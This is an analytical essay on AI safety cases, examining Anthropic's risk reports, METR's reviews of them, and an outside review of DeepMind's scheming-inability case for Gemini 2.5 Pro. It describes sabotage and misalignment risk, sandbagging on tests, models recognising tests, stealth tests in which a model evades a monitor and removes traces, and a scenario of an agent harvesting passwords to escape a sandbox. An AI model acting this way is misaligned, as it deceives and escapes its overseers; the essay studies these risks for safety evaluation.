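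The experiment would need far more than 20 people. If 40% of reviewers find the flaw in prose and 60% find it in a tree, the researchers would need about 97 readings of flawed cases in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need roughly 100 reviewers if each one reads one flawed case in each format. Few people specialise in AI safety cases, so the researchers would probably have to include safety engineers from other industries and report the engineers' results separately.

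Two more versions would test more directly how the figures and the story influence reviewers. Some reviewers could receive the tree with lower figures, which would reduce confidence in the top-level claim from 0.77 to 0.40. Others could receive the prose with its findings in a scattered order.

The critics Diemert and colleagues interviewed would expect high figures to make reviewers approve more flawed cases. Supporters of numbers would expect the figures to draw attention to the weakest claims, helping reviewers find more flaws. Both could be right if, for instance, specialists question a figure while other readers accept it. Time may also matter, so at least some participants should have as long as a real review would allow.

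## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Nobody has run such an experiment, but since October 2025 one outside reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has published its judgements of real AI safety cases, the risk reports of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. According to KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, it runs on donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and credits to run them. METR usually judges the argument separately from the risk, so readers can see how it responded when Anthropic supported a believable conclusion with a weak argument.

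### Prose claims and verbal risk levels

Anthropic's first risk report, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), was a trial run. It assessed the "sabotage risk" of Claude Opus 4, the risk that the model acts on its own against its developer's wishes and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had already concluded that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would depend on such a report.

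The pilot is a narrative case built around three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The claims about reliability and concealment are inability arguments, and the claim about goals is a trustworthiness argument. For each claim, Anthropic considered whether the model could have distorted the evidence, for example by performing badly on purpose, and judged this highly unlikely. It then examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as leaks that harm the company or bad advice inside a government. For each pathway, it described how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, monitoring and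 other factors. It concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic gave no probability because it thought the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. That is a fair reason not to give a single figure, but the company could still have published a range. A reader who sees "very low" cannot tell whether staff estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.1% to 5%.

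The prose also leaves it unclear how the supports for the conclusion combine. Anthropic relied on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. It warned that weakening any one of these could increase the risk substantially. These supports are not independent. Anthropic trusts its tests of the model's goals partly because the model seems too unreliable to deceive the testers, so if the model were more capable than it looked, several supports would weaken at once. If the four were independent and each failed one time in ten, all of them would fail together one time in 10,000, and removing one would raise that to one in 1,000, which is ten times higher but still low.

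In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader risk report that included a section on automated research. It again stated its claims in prose and its risk levels in words.

### A sum with words in place of numbers

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is closer to a structured argument. Its section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, most with a level stated in words in the heading. Anthropic separates known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed. It divides the unknown part into a context-dependent kind, which appears only in some situations, and a pervasive kind, which affects the model's behaviour generally.

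Combined, the claims amount to a sum of risks. In simplified notation, which is not Anthropic's own, the sum is

risk = *K*(1 − *m*) + *C*(1 − *m*) + *P*(1 − *n*) + *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Anthropic's level |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | Expected harm from known misalignment, before safeguards | Low |
| *C* | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment, before safeguards | Low |
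| *m* | Chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe in those two cases | Likely |
| *P* | Probability of unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| *n* | Chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe if misalignment is pervasive | Somewhat likely |
| *E* | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

The unit of harm here is one catastrophe. The term *P*(1 − *n*) is based on the worst-case assumption that a pervasively misaligned model causes a catastrophe unless safeguards stop it.

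Two of the eight claims support the sum but are not terms in it. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, which makes it more plausible that safeguards would work. It also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. If it had overlooked a kind of threat, the sum would be missing a term and would be too low.

Nobody can calculate the total risk from words alone. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, the risk from pervasive misalignment is 1% of the remaining 30%, or 0.3%. Another reader who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets 5% of the remaining 45%, or 2.25%. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the second result is 7.5 times the first.

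A reviewer can still draw some conclusions without numbers. No term can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the largest term. Adding the terms therefore can't hide a bad result the way averaging did in NASA's example with 21 hazards. If Anthropic raised one term to "high", it could not still call the total "low". But four terms at the top of the "low" range could add up to a total that deserves a higher rating, and Anthropic's wording doesn't rule that out.

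The separate levels for *m* and *n* are a strength. A developer who multiplied the chance of misalignment by one general figure for safeguards could commit the multiple-stage fallacy, because the safeguards might work much less well against the worst kind of model. Anthropic rates its safeguards "likely" to prevent harm from known or context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment. Its argument that pervasive misalignment poses little risk therefore depends heavily on *P* being small.

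Anthropic supports its low rating for *P* with four lines of evidence, each weaker than its conclusion that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' alignment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to go wrong and an examination of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

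Independent evidence can justify such a step. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and a reviewer starting at 50% would reach each figure from that line of evidence alone. Together, the four lines would reduce the probability to about 0.9% if they were independent, but it would stay at 15% if they all relied on the same information.

The four lines of evidence probably overlap to some extent. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, the current assessment would be less reliable, and the reassuring record of earlier models might be too. To check the inference from the four lines to "very unlikely", a reviewer would need to know how much they overlap, which is harder to establish than the strength of each one.

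The verbal levels also make it hard to follow changes over time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low", while the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. However, METR had recorded the original February rating for automated research as "very low". Anthropic revised the February report after METR's review, which may explain the difference, but a reader comparing summaries cannot tell whether the company thinks this risk has grown.

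### October 2025: METR agrees with the pilot

METR began its official review of the pilot on 20 August 2025 and published it two months later as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below the capability threshold.

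METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, called an assurance checklist. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests. Another was that Anthropic knew of no special reason why the test results would be misleading. METR wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

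Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it responds, and Anthropic's monitors check this text for signs of bad intentions. This monitoring is less informative if training has discouraged the model from writing down harmful thoughts. Anthropic first indicated that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

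This is the clearest case in METR's reviews where a question led to a change in the evidence. The factual error was about how the company had trained its model, so an outsider could not have found it by judging how coherent the narrative was. A probability would not have revealed it either, unless someone had asked where the figure came from.

METR then turned Anthropic's prose into a table of 16 claims. It recorded whether it agreed with each claim and rated most of them on the clarity and completeness of the evidence and the quality of the reasoning. It fully agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned concealment and dangerous goals. A reviewer can thus add structure that the original lacked. Judging claim by claim may also weaken the influence of the overall story, as Pennington and Hastie's later experiments suggest.

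Several of METR's objections concern evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it would look much the same whether or not the claim were true. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, because a very capable model could be just as easy to trick.

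Anthropic had also reported that auditors could find misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR was not surprised, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The result gave little information about whether the auditors would notice rare or subtle misbehaviour.

The main disagreement was about what the model's written reasoning could reveal. METR thought that Opus 4 might have simple misaligned tendencies that would not show up in this reasoning, and that Anthropic was overconfident in ruling them out. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion. METR still considered such tendencies unlikely to cause significant sabotage, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

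An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, largely because Anthropic revised its report in between. The published report was therefore a better safety case than the one METR first read, and readers who see only the final versions will underestimate how much METR found.

METR asked Anthropic to explain which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. It suggested defining "complex tasks" by how long they take, and asked the company to predict how its models would perform before testing them. These changes would make the claims easier to test, but METR did not ask Anthropic to give a probability for any of them.

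METR's verdict shows how loosely people use verbal risk levels. METR agrees in its executive summary that the risk is "low", but later in the review it agrees that the risk is "very low". The difference may have seemed unimportant in 2025, but it mattered by August 2026, when Anthropic moved its misalignment rating from one level to the other.

### March 2026: weeks without a major incident

METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the version of 11 February 2026 and a revised version it received on 3 March. METR says it wrote separate reviews because it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the later version.

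For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again used an unredacted copy of the report and other internal material. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but that several subclaims were weak. It agreed with the overall conclusion and said weeks of public deployment without major incidents had raised its confidence.

How much those weeks should count depends on the type of danger. Millions of users would soon notice obvious, frequent misbehaviour, but a model that caused serious harm only in rare situations could easily get through several weeks without a major incident. Suppose a dangerous model of this kind had a 90% chance of doing so and a safe model had a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.1, and a reviewer who was 90% confident beforehand that the model was safe should now be 91% confident.

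The quality of the search for incidents matters too. In its October review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that finding none would be more informative.

### May 2026: an inadequate argument for an accepted conclusion

In the broader February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR obtained answers to over two dozen questions and saw a draft internal review. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

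One objection was that the argument was too narrow. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could speed research up a great deal before then. That acceleration could add to the danger, so showing that researchers were still necessary was not enough.

METR's other main target was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. As METR put it in its summary of the review, the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

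- **Sample size.** A small group can agree by chance. Suppose a quarter of all staff believed that the model could automate their work. If the company asked ten people at random, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them held this belief.
- **Response options.** METR wanted more granular choices. If people can only say whether a model could replace a researcher, someone who now works twice as fast and someone who gets no help at all may both answer "no".
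- **Framing.** The wording of a question can influence the answer. For instance, people might respond differently to "Could the model replace a colleague?" and "How much longer would last month's work have taken without it?"
- **Calibration.** Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from surveys like this one, so a larger sample would not solve every problem.

Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Someone who skips a question may be unsure, may not have understood it, or may not want to give an unwelcome answer. In a small survey, one positive answer would be enough to change "nobody thinks so" to "someone does". The mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion, as confirmation bias would predict, but a single error is poor evidence of bias. Because the summary of the survey was coherent, finding the mistake required comparing the summary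 with the responses.

The survey shows that numbers do not always strengthen a case. A count of staff opinions depends on whom the company asked and what it asked them, even if it looks more objective than a paragraph of engineering judgement. METR wanted the survey to have a larger sample and better questions, with other kinds of evidence alongside it, especially measurements that would give earlier warning of progress.

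METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, after Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not carry out research in key fields, and nobody publicly reported that the model had automated one.

This outside evidence is probably stronger than the uneventful weeks in the March review. If Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, METR's tests would have had a good chance of detecting it, and some users would have had reason to announce it. Suppose the chance of neither happening was 30% if the model had the ability and 95% if it did not. A reviewer who was 90% confident that it lacked the ability should then become 97% confident.

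As in March, METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one of the changes Anthropic planned to make. It advised readers to use the original. Otherwise they might see only the corrected argument and assume it had always been there.

### Autumn 2026: more access and more redactions

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the section that contains the sum of risks. They call their review relatively lightweight because it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up METR's position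 as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low.

METR received far more material when it examined automated research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says this material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. According to KSL, Anthropic supplied data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

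On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It also concluded, in a passage KSL quotes, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

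Anthropic and METR disagreed largely about how to describe a number close to a threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

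Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it left out the most useful information, which was how close the speed-up was to two. A reader of "not yet by a factor of two" cannot tell whether the speed-up is 1.2 or 1.97. At 1.2 the company has time to prepare, while at 1.97 a small measurement error could mean that it has already passed the threshold. An equally short statement that gave the number with its uncertainty, such as "about 1.9, and possibly more than 2", would have informed the public better than either the number or the verbal comparison alone.

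Readers would also need to know what Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) indicates that the comparison was with the same work done without AI. METR compared progress with that of a year earlier. KSL reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

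Anthropic's threshold uses a third baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that overall progress must reach twice that rate, and that the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from other causes, such as more computing power. If progress a year ago was already 1.2 times as fast because of AI, doubling that pace would make progress 2.4 times as fast as before AI. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to overall progress.

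Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had said that week, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it might imminently meet the threshold.

METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence to check. In 2025, Anthropic made fairly small redactions to the pilot, and METR considered them reasonable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

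McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their research, which would increase the risks METR was concerned about. This is a serious argument, because a public safety case should not make the danger worse. But the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, whether METR expresses it as a narrative or as a probability.

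### Whether the argument made a difference

In the four reviews below, METR always agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk, although its opinion of the argument varied widely.

| Review | View of Anthropic's argument | Other evidence that METR used | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mostly adequate | Experience with earlier models | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Several weak subclaims | Weeks of public use | Agreed |
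| May 2026 | Inadequate | Its own tests and the lack of public reports | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Public version understated acceleration | Internal data and interviews | Agreed, but a threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR may have judged the argument separately from the conclusion, as a good reviewer should, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is bad. A developer's poorly run survey, for example, doesn't show that its model is dangerous. But METR may also have found the conclusion so plausible from the start that no flaw in the argument could have changed its mind.

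The steady agreement fits both explanations. If the models did pose little risk, a perfect reviewer would have reached the same conclusions as one who always agrees.

Some details suggest that METR separated the two judgements. In May it named the outside evidence it had relied on and said it would probably have disagreed without that evidence. In November it disputed the conclusion that the models were still below the threshold, which Anthropic had an interest in defending. A reviewer who simply accepted plausible conclusions would have had little reason to do either.

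It is harder to tell how much the arguments affected METR's confidence. In October 2025 METR wrote that its main disagreement had "slightly reduced" its confidence, which could mean a fall from 99% to 98% or from 90% to 80%. METR could use the before-and-after comparison that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, recording a rough probability before opening a report, after reading it and after considering other evidence. A good argument should raise METR's confidence more than a poor one for the same conclusion. If neither changed it, METR's confidence would not depend on the argument.

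METR could also decide in advance which results would make it reject the conclusion. For example, before running its own tests of a model's research ability, it could publish the score above which it would no longer call the risk very low. Otherwise, a reviewer who already believes the conclusion can find a reassuring fact to make up for almost any disappointing argument.

Another team could receive the outside evidence without the developer's report. If it reached the same conclusion with the same confidence, the report would have added little. A stricter test would give some reviewers a version of the report in which the developer draws a less favourable conclusion from the same evidence, such as "moderate" risk instead of "very low". If reviewers tended to agree with whichever conclusion they received, the developer's opinion would be influencing them more than the evidence.

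METR's answer came in May, too late to inform the February decision to release Opus 4.6. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence that appeared after the release. That evidence is relevant to whether the model should stay in use, but it could not have justified releasing it. By METR's account, someone deciding in February with only Anthropic's argument about automated research would have had good reason to reject that argument. If a review reports only whether the risk turned out to be low, readers may not learn that the argument was inadequate at the time of release.

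These few reviews are a narrow basis for general conclusions. METR wrote all of them about Anthropic, and some share evidence, so they are not independent tests of how reviewers behave. METR's staff are also specialists whose job is to look for flaws. A regulator with less time or technical knowledge might have accepted the survey in the February report or rejected the whole case because of it.

The reviews also cannot show whether the sum of risks worked better than the earlier prose. The models had changed by August, and METR gave the section with the sum only a lightweight review. METR made its most specific objection to a figure in a section about a different danger, after 11 weeks of access to internal data, so access could easily have mattered more than format.

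METR has also written a risk assessment itself instead of reviewing a developer's. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. If METR and a developer separately assessed the same models using the same evidence, any difference in their conclusions would help show how much the developer's own account affects a review.

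## The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). Unlike METR, which saw Anthropic's internal material and usually stated its own view of the risk, they worked almost entirely from published documents and judged only the argument. They wrote down their doubts after a first reading and returned to them at the end, so their review is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of whether a structured method changes a reviewer's judgement.

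### Two abilities and a shared premise

DeepMind published the case in May 2025 as a tree of claims in the CAE format. In one branch, it argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment. In the other branch, it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because the model did badly on tests used as proxies for them.

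DeepMind was mainly concerned about a model sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. It used five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests, some of which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules if it works out how to exploit the occasional checks. In one awareness test, the model can finish its task only by noticing and changing a setting that limits how much it can write.

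The argument can still hold if the tests of one ability are wrong, but it fails if harm does not require both abilities. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the reviewer can be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one. But if the reviewer is only 80% confident that harm requires both, the argument supports about 79% confidence in its conclusion, and further testing of the two abilities could not raise that above 80%.

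The reviewers praised DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly, listing possible defeaters and releasing its tests. They also found that the tree made a stronger claim than the prose. In the tree, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the abstract, models are "almost certainly incapable" of it, and the text repeatedly limits the claim to harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the tree broadly on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Still, someone who read only the tree would miss qualifications in the prose.

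### The first reading and the structured steps

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. All had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, but some had never worked on a safety case. They began by studying CAE and Assurance 2.0. A week later, each person read DeepMind's paper alone, listed their doubts and judged whether the case was complete. The structured review took another six weeks:

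| Step | Main result |
|---|---|
| Check the scope and purpose | No definition of severe harm and no clear statement of which decision the case supported |
| Check the format and logic | A list of 20 defeaters, matched to particular claims |
| Model the system | Eleven components, including memory, tools and monitors, while the tests mainly covered the language model itself |
| Work out routes to harm | Four classes of route, including some that required neither stealth nor awareness |
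| Check the theory and weigh the evidence | Counterexamples, weak citations and a grade for each group of test results |
| Write counter-cases | Three arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion |

Reviewers had already listed many of the problems that the structured steps developed after their first reading of the case, and the team thought from the start that it was incomplete. The steps therefore did not change the verdict, but mostly turned general doubts into specific objections that DeepMind could answer. Team members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more problems.

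In the scope check, the reviewers noted that DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also pointed out that situational awareness and planning make AI agents more useful, so DeepMind would be trying to build some of these abilities. Its case depended on models lacking them, so it needed to explain what would show that the case no longer held.

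The structured steps also left some things out. When the reviewers returned to their first lists, they found four significant points that they had not developed:

- The case covered whether the model could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated scheming ability as something a model either has or lacks, though a model might have it partially.
- A model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
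- DeepMind called the case an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight made it look like a control argument.

The last point is arguably one of the most important, because it determines what evidence DeepMind should have provided. One of the counter-cases examined oversight at length but did not settle which kind of argument DeepMind was making. A team that follows a fixed method should therefore keep its first impressions and check them again before finishing.

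The comparison cannot isolate the effect of structure. The reviewers had just studied the method when they first read the case, so they probably knew what to look for. They then spent six more weeks on the case, and six more weeks of unstructured reading would also have turned up new problems. They did not publish their individual first lists or record how probable they thought the top-level claim was at each stage. In a better comparison, the reviewers would have recorded their judgements before learning the method, and a second team would have had the same amount of time without it.

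### How the premise about employees came apart

DeepMind based its stealth requirement on the claim that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company. It reasoned that if the company oversees AI at least as closely, a model would need the same skill to sabotage it. The claim is easy to accept, since most large companies are not destroyed by employee sabotage.

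The tree made the stronger claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found two clear ones. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a critical system made a bad change, and the usual controls failed to stop it even though nobody needed to hide anything.

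CrowdStrike is the better counterexample. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both incidents were accidents, though, whereas DeepMind's argument was about sabotage. DeepMind could reply that very few of the changes engineers make cause this much damage, and that a saboteur would have to find one and avoid suspicion. But a colleague who misses an honest mistake would probably also miss the same mistake made on purpose, so a saboteur might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

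The reviewers then checked the claim's evidence, which DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples" in the tree. They found no formal threat modelling, case studies or worked examples in the paper. The closest thing was a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, which they called an "intuitive analogy". The analogy relied on the assumptions that ordinary oversight had worked in the past, that companies would watch AI at least as closely as they watch people, and that AI resembled people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind's own list of defeaters cast doubt on the last two. For example, DeepMind noted that a company might weaken oversight to save money and that a model can act faster than a person can check.

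The evidence for the awareness requirement had a similar problem. DeepMind labelled it "expert consensus" and cited two sources. The sources supported the idea that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but not the idea that "basic" awareness was the right minimum. One of them also described ways AI can go wrong without any situational awareness.

The tree's labels hid these weaknesses by making it look as if DeepMind had more evidence than it did. But the tree also put the claim about employees in a separate box, which made it easy for a reviewer to ask what supported that claim.

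The reviewers raised further challenges by analysing routes to harm themselves. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in what should be an isolated environment, but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects passwords and establishes itself on outside computers. It would need hacking and planning skills to do this, and stealth and awareness would help but would not be required.

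This scenario is a good objection to the broad claim in the tree but a weaker one to the narrower claim about scheming, because the danger begins with an employee's mistake. The reviewers rated the scenario moderately plausible without giving a figure. Readers could easily overestimate its likelihood, as forecasters did when they judged a detailed path to a diplomatic break more likely than the break itself.

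A more direct objection to the narrower claim is that the software around a model can supply part of both abilities. Memory can accumulate facts about the deployment over many sessions, and a series of individually harmless steps can get past monitors that check each step separately.

### Five grades instead of likelihood ratios

Two reviewers tried to weigh the test results using likelihood ratios, but the team decided not to publish any figures because it judged that the probabilities would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. Instead of figures, the team chose from five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

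| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The same test results can support a narrow claim much better than a broad one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model that could use stealth in settings like the tests would fail 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 6.3, which would raise an undecided reviewer's confidence in the narrow claim from 50% to 86%. But a model that becomes stealthy only with the memory and tools it has in real use might fail the same tests 60% of the time. The ratio for the broad claim is 1.6, which would raise the reviewer's confidence in it from 50% to only 61%.

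Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, carry it out and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. The customer support test was less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning.

The eleven awareness tests provided less evidence than eleven independent tests would have. Nine of them required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total. If each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent failures would raise an undecided reviewer's confidence to 99%, but three would raise it only to 77%. The tests also recorded only what the model did, so a model that noticed the setting and left it alone would have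 looked unaware.

The two people who weighed the evidence said the exercise was valuable because it made them examine the tests from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. This admission is notable because Robin Bloomfield, who helped design the review, was among those who had recommended such measures. It also supports the practitioners who doubted that experts could turn their understanding of a case into numbers.

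The grades are just as subjective, though, and like Anthropic's verbal risk levels, they can be read in different ways. "Moderate" could mean a likelihood ratio of 3 or 10, which would raise an undecided reviewer's probability from 50% to either 75% or 91%. The reviewers could have published rough numerical ranges for the few most important tests. DeepMind could then have seen whether it disagreed with the reviewers about the strength of the evidence or only about how much evidence a deployment requires.

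The team did not estimate confidence in the top-level claim either. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers do that once the argument is sound, and this one still had too many unanswered defeaters. Readers therefore learn that the team found the argument inadequate, but not how likely it thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was to cause severe harm.

### Counter-cases and judging first

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case has not justified its conclusion. It does not have to show that the system will cause harm. The reviewers brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

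The first objection was that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on the tests. DeepMind acknowledged this but gave no argument for ruling it out. A model with some strategic awareness would have the means and a motive to fail tests of awareness, so treating failure as inability partly assumes what DeepMind was trying to prove.

The second challenged the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut the model down. In DeepMind's own tests, models had swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

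The reviewers argued that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. DeepMind would also need to show, for example, that it controls changes between model versions, protects its tests from tampering and employs competent safety staff.

The jury experiments suggest that a connected argument for the other side could help balance the influence of the developer's account. But a counter-case can mislead in the same way, so the developer should have a chance to answer it.

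Some counter-cases are also too general. In the first, the reviewers argued that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a system whose workings are hidden. If that is right, it defeats every safety case that relies only on such tests, including one for a harmless model. It may be a good reason to demand other kinds of evidence, but it does not help a reviewer distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from a safer or more dangerous model. The objection that nine awareness tests followed one pattern is more specific, and DeepMind could fix that problem.

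Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend that reviewers answer important questions themselves before reading the developer's answers. Reviewers would work out the routes to harm, decide how much rigour the case needs, identify its weakest parts and estimate the remaining risk. Each would do this alone before the group discussion, so that neither the developer nor a confident colleague could influence their initial judgements. The reviewers found this time-consuming but thought it gave them a deeper understanding of the case.

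The reviewers could only partly follow their own advice. DeepMind had not published a full analysis of the routes to harm or of the rigour required, so the reviewers did both analyses themselves, but they had all already read DeepMind's paper. DeepMind had raised 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' published list. Both teams may have noticed the same real weaknesses, or DeepMind's list may have influenced the reviewers. A stricter procedure would give reviewers a description of the system and the raw test results, ask for their judgements, and only then show them the developer's argument.

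### Whether the case was only research

The reviewers held DeepMind's case to the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one. DeepMind's framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, but the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case. If DeepMind intended the case only as research, the complaints that it lacks a hazard log or doesn't name the decision it supports are much weaker.

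Google later used the inability argument to support a judgement about a real risk, which suggests that the argument was more than research. In the tests described in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google wrote that it did not tie these tests to "explicit risk acceptance criteria". Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

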